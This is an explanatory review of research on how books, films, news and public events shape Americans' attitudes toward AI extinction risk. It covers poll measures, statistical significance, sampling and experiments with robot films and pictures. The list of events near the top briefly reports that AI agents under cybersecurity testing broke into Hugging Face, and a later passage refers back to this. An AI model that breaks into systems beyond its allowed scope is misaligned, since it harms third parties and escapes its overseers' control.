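# How books, films and news events change public attitudes toward AI risk: the measured effects

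## What is measured, and how a change in attitude can be detected

Public attitudes toward AI risk are what people believe and feel about the harm that artificial intelligence could do. The harms range from faked videos and lost jobs to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity. Pollsters have asked Americans about existential risk for years. In recent years campaigners have tried to change public attitudes with books, open letters and public talks, while films and news reports have reached much larger audiences, often without that aim. Whether researchers find that any of this changed attitudes depends a good deal on what they count as a change and whom they ask. Most of the evidence is American and a smaller part is British, so it is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

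### The books, films and events

Researchers call the thing a person has seen, read or heard about an exposure. These come up again and again:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the "pause letter", which asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
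- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superhuman AI.
- 27 March 2026: the documentary *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas.
- July 2026: AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- 28 July 2026: more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to back tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.
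- September 2026: Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

The book and the documentary differ in content as well as reach. The book argues one side. The documentary gives time to optimists and to the heads of AI companies, and Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, judged that it aims more to start a conversation than to settle one. A film like that could make viewers think of AI as a danger without raising their estimate of how likely the danger is.

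### Five outcomes that people run together

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, pointed out that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. A headline that "Americans are worried about AI" could therefore be right or wrong about the same people, depending on whether "worried" refers to what they believe or what they prioritize. It helps to distinguish five outcomes.

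Awareness is whether a person names AI unprompted when asked what could cause human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works to raise this awareness, asks Americans to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". The question is open because a list that includes AI would remind people of it. YouGov (2025) instead showed people a list of threats and let them pick up to three. In 2023 about 17% chose AI from YouGov's list, according to Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, while 12% named it unprompted to the Observatory that April, though the samples also differed. With the open question, someone who knows the whole argument about AI but thinks war, climate change and a pandemic are likelier is counted as unaware, so measured awareness could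 fall after a nuclear crisis even if no one had forgotten about AI.

Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks about a specific risk. YouGov (2026) asked how concerned Americans were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 45% were very or somewhat concerned. Six months later the figure in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was 73%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the questions were worded differently. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems could "potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with than AI actually ending the human race. YouGov also recorded 18% as "not sure", whereas the concerned and unconcerned in Quinnipiac's poll add up to 98%. Concern questions are also ambiguous, because some people answer how bad extinction would be, and others how much it troubles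 them given how unlikely they think it is.

Perceived probability is the chance, in percent, that a person gives to such an outcome. A typical question, from Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Respondents chose among seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may push estimates up. Moving one range in the middle of the scale counts as a 20-point change, and a smaller change of mind may not register. People also don't always mean the number they give. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reported that many people who did not see the risk at all would still give a figure, sometimes a high one.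 Results also depend on which average is used. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%.

Issue importance is how high a person ranks AI among the problems that matter to them or decide their vote. A pollster working for the news outlet Puck asked likely voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country, then the second biggest. In Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% put AI first and 29% put the cost of living first. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% put AI first. In both months, 4% ranked AI first or second. Because importance is relative, AI can drop in the ranking when prices rise, even if nobody has become less worried about it.

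Support for regulation is the least precisely defined of the five, because "regulation" can mean many things. On YouGov's scale from "much more regulated" to "much less regulated", 48% chose "much more regulated". In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey report from the University of Pennsylvania, 68% thought the government had done too little. Quinnipiac asked about a specific measure, independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked separately about a pause on certain AI research and a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Many pollsters also borrow the Center for AI Safety's sentence and ask whether reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. That question falls somewhere between concern and support for policy, because a person can agree with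 it and still oppose every actual law.

### Designs for finding an effect

The simplest design compares people who have seen a film with people who have not, or people who follow AI news with people who do not. It can show that the two groups think differently, but not that the film or the news caused the difference, since people who choose to see a film about dangerous machines may have already been worried about them. Analysts can adjust for recorded traits such as age or education, but not for traits that nobody recorded.

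A survey experiment gets round this by assigning the material at random, so researchers can attribute a difference between groups to the material if it is larger than chance would produce. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used this method with AI experts, not the public. Each expert read one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The control group read the fourth, a magazine article about AI that avoided the subject of existential risk, and their answers indicate what all the experts would have said without a warning.

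The weakness of experiments is that they are artificial. In ordinary life people skip articles, half-watch films and hear rebuttals the next day, whereas participants in an experiment read what the researcher gives them and usually answer questions minutes later. Some also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect.

It is hard to assign people at random to an evening lecture, so organisers tend to use a before-and-after test, which asks the same people the same questions just before and just after the event, with no control group. Kestin and Soares did this at a Harvard talk about the book on 11 March 2026. About 180 people came, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match the answers of 89. Such a test can show that these people's answers changed during the event, but not how much of the change came from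 the arguments and how much from politeness or from seeing the questions a second time. The speaker was Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% of the matched participants already agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase (a ceiling effect).

A tracker is a question that a pollster repeats in the same words, over months or years, to fresh samples of the public. With a tracker, researchers can establish roughly when opinion in a whole country moved and by how much, which none of the designs above can do. Good ones are scarce: Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes long-run, comparable opinion data on AI as rare, since most surveys are snapshots. Even a careful series can have a seam in it.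 Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists six readings, from November 2021 to June 2026, of whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. In the first of them Pew used a longer question that explained what AI programs do, so the 2021 figure is not strictly comparable with the rest. (Pew recruits from a standing panel, hence the name, but the series compares national shares and does not follow individuals.)

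Trackers usually can't show what caused a change in attitude. Three of the eight exposures listed above fell between July and September 2026, so a rise between a June poll and an October poll could be due to any of them, or to something else in the news. A single poll after an event is even weaker evidence. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented a September poll as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", but without an earlier reading of the same question, that describes only the timing.

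In a panel study, researchers interview the same people again after an interval. Annenberg re-interviewed 1,241 of the 1,330 adults from its February–March 2026 survey in June and July. A panel can show who changed their views and in which direction, whereas a tracker shows only the net change, which may be zero even when many people have changed their minds. Following individuals also makes the estimate more precise. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose by about 12 points between the two Annenberg surveys. Comparing the two full samples gave a 95% interval of 6.9 to 16.6 points, and following the same people narrowed it to between 9.0 and 16.1. However, some people drop out of panels, and being interviewed about AI may make a person pay attention to it. A panel also does not establish what caused a change unless the researchers assigned something at random at the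 start. An experiment that questions its subjects again weeks later combines random assignment with repeat interviews, and it gives the best evidence on whether an effect lasts.

### When a difference is bigger than luck

Two surveys of different people will give different results even if nobody in the country has changed their mind. The standard error of a difference measures how large such accidental gaps tend to be. If a share $p_1$ of $n_1$ people gave an answer in one survey, and a share $p_2$ of $n_2$ people gave it in another, then

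$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

By convention, researchers take a difference seriously once it exceeds about two standard errors. A gap that large would appear about one time in twenty if attitudes had not changed.

The Observatory's awareness surveys have 300 respondents each. Its reading was 24% in December 2025 and 34% in a later survey in 2026. Put those in the formula and the standard error is

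$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{300} + \frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{300}} \approx 0.037,$$

or 3.7 points. The ten-point rise is therefore about 2.7 standard errors, and luck is an unlikely explanation. The same calculation for an earlier step in the series, from 12% to 15%, gives a standard error of 2.8 points, so the three-point rise is only about one standard error. It may have been real, but the surveys were too small to tell. To detect a rise of that size the Observatory would have needed roughly 1,000 people each time.

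### Who is in the sample

The margin of error formula covers only the chance error from random selection, and many polls do not select people at random. The formula is justified by probability sampling, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Annenberg and Pew use panels recruited this way. YouGov and the Harvard Harris Poll (2026) use opt-in panels, made up of people who signed up to take surveys. The Observatory finds its respondents on Prolific, a website where people do online studies for pay.

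Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample resembles the country. Harvard Harris weights by age, region, race, income, education, party and ideology, among other variables. In YouGov's April 2026 survey the weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so one respondent could count for nearly a hundred times as much as another. Weighting reduces precision, including in probability samples. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67, which makes its standard errors about 1.3 times larger than the simple formula gives. A design effect of that size would reduce the Observatory's ten-point rise from 2.7 standard errors to about 2.1, just above the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

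Weighting cannot correct for a trait that the pollster did not measure. People who do paid studies online probably spend more time online than most people and may have read more about AI, which would inflate measured awareness in every survey drawn from them. If that bias stays constant, it largely cancels when surveys are compared, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single result. The Observatory likewise does not consider its 34% figure very meaningful by itself and draws its conclusions from the rise.

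## Surveys that compare people who watch science fiction or follow the news with people who do not

Survey results are mixed on whether people who watch a lot of science fiction think better or worse of intelligent machines, but people who follow technology news tend to think better of them. None of these surveys assigned people to watch or read anything. The most detailed data are American and date from spring 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly talked to a capable AI system.

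### Science fiction viewers

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve films with robots in leading roles they had seen, then had them complete an 11-item scale of negative attitudes toward robots. People who had seen more of the films were less negative. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films seen accounts for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Seeing each of three films with friendly robots (*Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*) was associated with slightly warmer attitudes. There was no detectable link between attitudes and seeing any of the films with menacing robots, including *The Terminator*. The researchers did not adjust for age, education or any other characteristic of the viewers.

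A larger American survey, with many more controls, found almost no overall link. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,936 adults in March 2020 and re-interviewed 1,205 of them about six months later. They asked how often people watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology with family, friends or co-workers, with four possible answers from "nearly every day" to less than a few times a month. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by averaging answers on whether the person favoured developing AI, funding AI research with public money and banning AI altogether, with the last answer reversed.

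The researchers then used regression to estimate how opinion differs between people who differ in one habit but match on the other recorded traits. They controlled for total television viewing, party, ideology, religious attendance, deference to scientific authority, reliance on technology, gender, age, race, education and income. For the second interview, they also controlled for how much each person had supported AI in the first.

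With all that held constant, each step up the science fiction scale was associated with 0.02 points more support for AI at the second interview, with a standard error of 0.03. Over the three steps from the bottom of the scale to the top, the estimated difference is 0.06 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to +0.2. That is close to zero on a five-point scale. Opposite effects could still be canceling out, because the question grouped *Star Trek*, which has a helpful android, with *The Terminator*.

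Brewer and colleagues did find differences between subgroups. Among people who followed technology news regularly, the model predicted support of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who never watched science fiction. Among people who ignored technology news, the two groups hardly differed. Conversation, unlike news, was linked to lower support among science fiction fans, with a prediction of 1.77 for those who talked about technology regularly and 2.65 for those who never did. The researchers suggest that mostly upbeat news coverage made the menacing films look implausible, while conversation focused on the frightening ones. Nobody recorded the conversations, so this is a guess. The gaps are also predictions for people at the extremes of two scales at once. Adding the combinations of science fiction with news, science fiction with conversation, and news with conversation to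 the model explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in support.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 US residents in the same spring, with quotas for age, education and gender. They measured media use by asking where people got their information about AI. People who named entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to believe that it could replace human jobs, with odds 1.39 times as high, but the result was similar for people who named the news, whose odds were 1.45 times as high.

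The researchers found stronger associations when they compared people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically with people who disagreed. They report that the first group was 1.3 times more likely to believe that AI can take over the world, but that figure is an odds ratio. The percentages who believed it were 24% and 19%. With groups of 455 and 175 people, that gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The paper reports much stronger significance, possibly because the test also included people who neither agreed nor disagreed. The group that found entertainment realistic was less likely to think AI could replace jobs (54% against 69%). Among people who were either optimistic or pessimistic about the future of AI, 83% of that group were optimistic, against 64% of the other.

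Nader and colleagues used no controls in any of these comparisons. The causal order is also unclear, because someone who already thinks machines could seize power has a good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic.

The results of the three surveys differ in direction partly because the researchers measured different things. One person could easily like robots, support AI research and believe that a takeover is possible. None of the researchers asked how worried people were about extinction or how likely they thought it was. The closest question to regulation was about banning AI, and Brewer and colleagues report it only as part of their three-question average.

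### People who follow the news

Following technology news was the only habit that still predicted support for AI at the second interview after Brewer and colleagues applied their controls. Each step up the news scale was associated with 0.10 points more support, or a difference of about 0.3 points between people who seldom followed such news and those who followed it nearly every day. For comparison, women scored 0.22 points lower than men in the same model. Learning from documentaries, magazines, podcasts or social media did not predict support.

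They favour the tone of the coverage as the explanation. They read 114 stories about AI that major American newspapers and broadcasters published between the two interviews. Journalists presented AI as a source of social progress in 55% of the stories, and as a Pandora's box, a technology with uncontrollable or catastrophic effects, in 33%. A frame is a storyline like these, and a "frame in mind" is the one a person uses to think about the subject. To identify people's frames in mind, the researchers asked them in the first interview what first came to mind about AI. Nearly half gave a neutral answer such as "robots" or "computers", 13% gave one that fitted Pandora's box, and 9% gave one that fitted social progress. Only 56 people, about 3% of the sample, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world.

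Each step up the technology news scale multiplied the odds of a progress answer by 1.27 and of a Pandora's box answer by 1.34. Science fiction viewing predicted neither answer. Viewers were more likely to mention a fictional AI, but people who mentioned one were no more hostile to the technology than anyone else. People who gave a progress answer scored 0.39 points higher on support, and people who gave a Pandora's box answer scored 0.26 points lower. Because the answers and opinions came from the same interview, people may have chosen an answer to justify an opinion they already held.

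If the researchers are right about tone, followers of the news were more favourable because there was more good news about AI than bad. More negative coverage would then weaken or reverse the association, so the 2020 result is a poor guide to how news affected opinion in a year when AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

More recent surveys suggest that media use matters less than some other factors. Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, tested four explanations for opinions of AI on 981 US adults. Trust was the strongest predictor, followed by the ways people cope with a perceived threat from AI, then media use, then knowledge. *In AI We Trust* (Yang, Krause and colleagues, 2024), a nationally representative American survey, also linked trust to support for AI. The link between people's media diet and their trust in those who manage AI differed between liberals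 and conservatives. Wen and Chen, in *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology* (2024), surveyed 502 people in Taiwan and found that science news and knowledge mattered more than political ideology for views of present-day AI.

### Why the audiences differed before they watched anything

Of the 287 people in the robot film survey, 132 were at a Secret Cinema event in London in June 2010. Ticket-holders at these events dress up and explore a warehouse of sets and actors before seeing a film without being told its title. That month it was *Blade Runner*. The other 155 people answered online after seeing a notice on a university bulletin board, on Facebook or elsewhere. Riek and colleagues wrote that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology.

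Interest in technology could account for a lot. Suppose that it leads people both to watch robot films and to like robots, and that the films themselves change nobody's mind. The correlation between films and liking would then be the product of two others:

$$r_{\text{films, liking}} = r_{\text{interest, films}} \times r_{\text{interest, liking}}$$

If interest in technology had a correlation of 0.53 with each of the two variables, it would produce the whole observed correlation of 0.28. Correlations of 0.4, a plausible figure, would produce 0.16, more than half of it. The researchers did not measure interest in technology, so there is no way to subtract its effect.

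There is good evidence that such a common cause exists. *Conditional Values* (2026), which compares attitudes toward AI across many countries, identifies general belief in the benefits of science and technology as the most consistent predictor of a favourable view of AI. Removing that one survey question lowered the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen supporter above a randomly chosen non-supporter) by about 0.02. That is a small drop, perhaps because other questions capture some of the same outlook, but the pattern appears in many countries. People with that outlook probably also read more technology news.

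Brewer and colleagues did more than the others to deal with this. They controlled for deference to scientific authority, which captures some of the outlook. They also controlled for earlier support, which removes much of the initial gap between news followers and others. Some of that gap probably remains, because three questions measure a person's support imperfectly, and the remainder would look like change six months later. Interest in technology, which they did not measure directly, could also have kept raising people's support between the interviews, with or without the news. Some of the 0.3 points therefore probably reflects who reads technology news rather than the effect of reading it.

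Self-selection can be much worse than this. Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, looked for respondents on Reddit forums about science fiction and AI, and then through their own personal networks. Of the 121 respondents, 41 had doctorates. All but eight said science fiction had influenced their views of AI, which is roughly what one would expect from people found that way.

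### What people remember, and what they know without watching

All these surveys rely on people's own accounts of what they watch and read, and few people could say accurately how often they watch science fiction. If they misremember at random, the true association may be larger than the measured one. If people who are keen on AI remember more of what they have seen about it, the measured association is inflated. The film survey also counted a film seen once in childhood the same as one seen the week before.

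People's own reports of what influenced them are even weaker evidence. In *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India, and 67.5% said science fiction films were a primary influence on their views of AI. The sample is small, and the students cannot know what they would have thought without the films.

Interviews in Budapest show that people can misjudge how much science fiction influences them. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates from outside science and technology courses, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked the genre. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those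 eight had brought it up unprompted.

That remark points to a problem with every comparison of viewers and non-viewers. People who never watch the films pick up the same stories through jokes, memes and conversation, so the surveys can detect only the effect of extra viewing on top of what nearly everyone has absorbed. The American survey would have found the same flat result for science fiction whether the genre had affected nobody or had affected viewers and non-viewers equally.

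Vicsek and Pinter also asked the students to describe a very bad future with AI and a very good one, regardless of likelihood, and asked separately what they thought would really happen. The students described bad futures easily, and about a third summed theirs up with the name of a film ("Like the Matrix!"). Their good futures were mostly vague or limited to machines doing household chores. Yet most students thought the films exaggerated, and they typically placed anything like them 100 to 200 years away. A few had reacted against the gloom and become more positive about AI. If this holds beyond 60 students in one city, fiction could make people more likely to name AI as a possible cause of extinction without raising the probability they give it. The researchers add that some people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot.

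The students interviewed in 2024–25 relied less on films and more on their own use of AI than those interviewed before ChatGPT. They also worried more about misinformation and jobs. Some thought chatbots had made the old plots more plausible, while others thought using chatbots had shown the films were exaggerated.

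## Experiments with films, stories and pictures

A handful of experiments avoid the problem of who chooses to watch science fiction by assigning people what to see or read. Most are small or brief, and the two largest date from 2013 and 2020. In the small ones, a story about a friendly robot gave people a clearer idea of robots or made them less uneasy about them. In the large ones, reminders of hostile machines from films did little to change overall public opinion. No one seems to have randomly assigned people to watch a whole film about a hostile AI, though we would learn most about fear from that experiment.

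### A whole film with a friendly robot

Appel, Krause and colleagues recruited 65 students from introductory social science classes for *Meaning Through Fiction* and showed each one of two films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. In the control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, three journalists go to interview the inventor of a time machine. Both are science fiction films from 2012 that run a little under 90 minutes, and the students found them equally absorbing, so the comparison isolates the effect of the robot from that of science fiction in general. The researchers dropped nine people who had heard of one of the films or did not finish the second survey, which left 56, including 29 who had seen *Robot and Frank*.

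The students filled in a questionnaire straight after the film and another online about 16 days later. Some questions measured how clear an idea they had of robots that care for old people, for example whether they could name chores such a robot might do. Others asked whether these robots fitted their own principles, and whether they would use one for themselves in old age or for a relative. The students answered every question on a scale from 1 to 5.

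The film made the idea of a care robot much clearer. Students who had seen it scored 1 point higher than the control group straight afterwards, with a standard error of 0.23, and 0.97 points higher two weeks later. Part of this is close to a memory test, because the film shows a robot looking after an old man. Their willingness to use a robot was only 0.16 points higher than the control group's at first and 0.12 points higher later, with standard errors of about 0.25. The film may still have affected willingness, because with so few people the data fit any true effect between about −0.3 and +0.7. The researchers would have needed about 350 students for a difference of 0.2 points to reach two standard errors.

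Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robot also felt that it suited them better, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three steps gives the size of this route from the film to willingness:

$$1.00 \times 0.38 \times 0.79 \approx 0.30$$

The 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.70, and the estimate two weeks later was 0.32. But the film's overall effect on willingness was only 0.16, so its other effects must add up to about −0.14. The researchers suggest that a clearer idea of robots may put some people off. The calculation is also weakened because the researchers randomised only the film. The other two steps are correlations between answers on the same questionnaire, and a student who liked robots from the start would probably give favourable answers throughout.

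*Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015) reports an earlier field experiment in which 75 people met Telenoid, a puppet-sized, humanlike robot that transmits a human operator's voice and facial expressions. Beforehand, some read a short story with Telenoid as the main character, some read a factual leaflet about it, and some read nothing. People who had read the story found the robot less eerie than either of the other groups did. The leaflet group's result suggests that facts about the robot weren't enough to produce the effect. The experiment took place at an Austrian technology museum, and the operator did not know what each visitor had read (OnFiction, *Research Bulletin*, 2015), so the operator could not have favored the story readers.

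Neither experiment measured fear of existential risk from AI. Appel and colleagues warn that a film portraying technology as a dangerous product of human hubris might have given more negative results.

### "Killer robots" and reminders of science fiction

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human deciding to, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using pop culture to scare people. Both sides assume that the phrase increases public opposition to the weapons.

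Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether reminding people of science fiction changes their attitudes toward autonomous weapons. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample, chosen at random, answered this question before the ones about autonomous weapons, so they had science fiction fresh in mind. Psychologists call this priming. The other half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's attitudes. They describe the results on Good Authority, a political science site.

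Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter's earlier survey found that support for a ban campaign was the same whether the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and answering the film questions first seemed to strengthen their opposition. Young and Carpenter found this order effect only among the most devoted viewers. In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of the research, Pintér (2026) reports that the polling company YouGov ran the survey in 2013, and that people who watched frightening franchises such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than people who watched hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

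Only part of this evidence is experimental. Young and Carpenter randomised the order of the questions, so a difference between fans who got the film questions first and fans who got them last is probably an effect of being reminded of the films. They could not randomise how many films people had seen over the years, so the comparisons between fans and everyone else, and between *Terminator* and *Star Trek* audiences, have the same weakness as the surveys of viewers. Effects that appear only in a subgroup are also more likely to be flukes, because researchers can check many subgroups in one sample.

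The null results have limits too. With 500 people in each half, the standard error of the difference between the halves on a yes-or-no question is about 3 points, so a reminder that moved opinion by 4 or 5 points could easily have gone undetected. Opposition was already high, which left less room for it to rise. The people who got no reminder had also been exposed to science fiction. If most Americans already think of *The Terminator* when a pollster asks about autonomous weapons, asking them about films first adds little.

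This is still the best evidence on fiction and regulation, because a ban is a specific policy. Young and Carpenter concluded that the campaigners' language probably doesn't explain why so many Americans opposed the weapons.

### Pictures of Skynet and Ultron

The largest experiment used pictures. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. They ran it within the March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults that Brewer and colleagues later used to study viewing habits. Everyone read a short definition of AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of four texts and, separately, one of four sets of pictures, for sixteen combinations.

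One group read that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Another read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both claims and a fourth read neither. The pictures showed household assistants (an Amazon Echo Dot and the Siri logo), two real personal robots, or menacing AIs from films. The film pictures showed a Terminator robot, the logo of Skynet (the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films) and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. One group saw no pictures.

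People then answered the three questions that make up the 0-to-4 scale of support in Brewer and colleagues' study. The questions were about developing, funding and banning AI.

Pictures alone had no detectable effect on support, accounting for about 0.2% of its variation, which is within the range of chance. The texts had a slightly larger effect. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful claim, 2.50 among those who read neither claim and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one, which was about the end of humanity. Only the gap between the hopeful and frightening claims was statistically significant.

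The pictures did change support in combination with the texts. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful claim beside the household assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the frightening claim beside Skynet and Ultron. Bingaman and colleagues think that when a picture and a text have the same message, each helps people interpret the other, whereas a picture of Ultron alone may mean little to someone who doesn't know the character.

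The half-point gap is a misleading measure of what the pictures did, because it compares groups that differ in both text and picture. These are also the two most extreme of sixteen groups of about 120 people each. Even if no treatment had any effect, the highest and lowest of sixteen groups that size would differ by roughly 0.3 points on average. A better guide is the researchers' estimate that the combinations explain about 1% of the variation in support.

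Bingaman and colleagues measured only immediate effects and recommended that others study how long the effects last. Brewer and colleagues asked many of the same people about support for AI again six months later, so researchers may be able to check this with existing data. It would be surprising if one sentence and a couple of pictures still had an effect after six months.

### Series, clips and written scenarios

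Recent experiments with fiction are scarce given how much new fiction about AI there is. In *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Brandt used clips from the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", in which a company makes a digital copy of a woman's mind to run her house. The company breaks the copy's resistance by leaving it alone with nothing to see or do for what feels to it like weeks. Brandt randomly assigned 102 American students to watch one of three versions. The shortest, about four and a half minutes long, showed the copy learning what it is. The second added the copy's training, and the longest, about twelve minutes, also showed the copy at work.

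Students who saw the longest version felt more sympathy and concern for the copy than students who saw the shortest. But all three groups gave similar answers to general questions about whether sentient AI would be good for humanity, whether people should be able to own it and how likely it is to exist one day. Men put that likelihood at 74% on average and women at 57%.

Every group saw some of the episode, so the experiment can't show whether watching *Black Mirror* changes anyone's mind compared with not watching it. Brandt also removed 67 people who had not completed the survey. If more of them dropped out during the longer clips, the remaining groups may not have been comparable. In this story the AI is the victim and the threat comes from people, so viewers' sympathy for it is weak evidence of whether a story about a dangerous AI would frighten them.

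Pintér describes a 2024 study by Kumar and Rukmini in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about people interacting with robots. Nearly half then thought a technological takeover was realistic, and 77.3% thought mechanisation would fundamentally transform the world by 2030. Pintér points out that Kumar and Rukmini didn't ask what the students had thought beforehand. They also don't appear to have had a control group. Engineering students might well have given the same answers without the films.

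*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments in which people received personalised what-if scenarios made with an AI system. The scenarios were about satellites and science funding, not AI risk, and they made distant policy risks feel closer. The same increase in closeness was associated with a difference in attitude about one and a half times as large for satellites as for science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and ideology explained more of people's views on it. The researchers considered this consistent with the idea that stories change attitudes more when people haven't yet settled on a view, but they could not confirm it because they did not vary how settled people's views were. If the idea is right, a story about AI would have changed more minds in 2020 than it would after years of heavy coverage.

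No one appears to have published a controlled test of *The AI Doc*, though one would be fairly easy to run now. The film had reached Netflix, Amazon Prime and YouTube by mid-September, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). The Center, whose co-founders appear in the film, estimates that hundreds of millions of people can now easily watch it. Researchers could ask a random half of a sample to watch it at home and the other half to watch an unrelated documentary, then question everyone again a month later. Some people in the control group might watch *The AI Doc* on their own in the meantime, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

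### Why the results differ

These experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers tested different things. Appel and colleagues showed people a film that almost none of them would otherwise have seen. Young and Carpenter, and Bingaman and colleagues, mostly reminded people of films they already knew about. A reminder can only bring out attitudes and images that people already have. If it has no effect, the films may never have influenced anyone, or may have influenced people so thoroughly that a reminder adds nothing.

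The length of exposure differed just as much. Watching a film for ninety minutes with other viewers is a far stronger treatment than seeing a still picture beside a survey question. Two weeks later, the students who had seen *Robot and Frank* still had a clearer idea of care robots, although they were no more willing to use one than the control group. This is the only delayed measurement in these experiments with fiction.

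It is also unclear how far opinions about robots carry over to AI in general. A care robot has a body, one job and an owner who can usually switch it off, while the usual arguments about extinction concern software that could copy itself and act in many places at once. People also judge fictional robots differently from real ones. In a thesis on attitudes to robots, Naneva showed people identical robots and varied whether they seemed fictional or real. People who thought the robots were real reported more positive attitudes toward them and toward robots in general. Their implicit attitudes, which psychologists infer from indirect tests, did not differ. Perhaps fiction brings hostile robots to mind, or perhaps people think better of machines that exist. A favourable response to a robot in a museum may therefore not predict the response to one in a film.

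The researchers also did not ask how worried people were that AI would cause human extinction, or how likely they thought it was. Brandt's question about the likelihood of sentient AI comes closest, but whether a machine is sentient does not determine whether it is dangerous. These experiments with fiction provide no direct evidence about awareness, concern or perceived probability.

### Did *The Terminator* make the public afraid?

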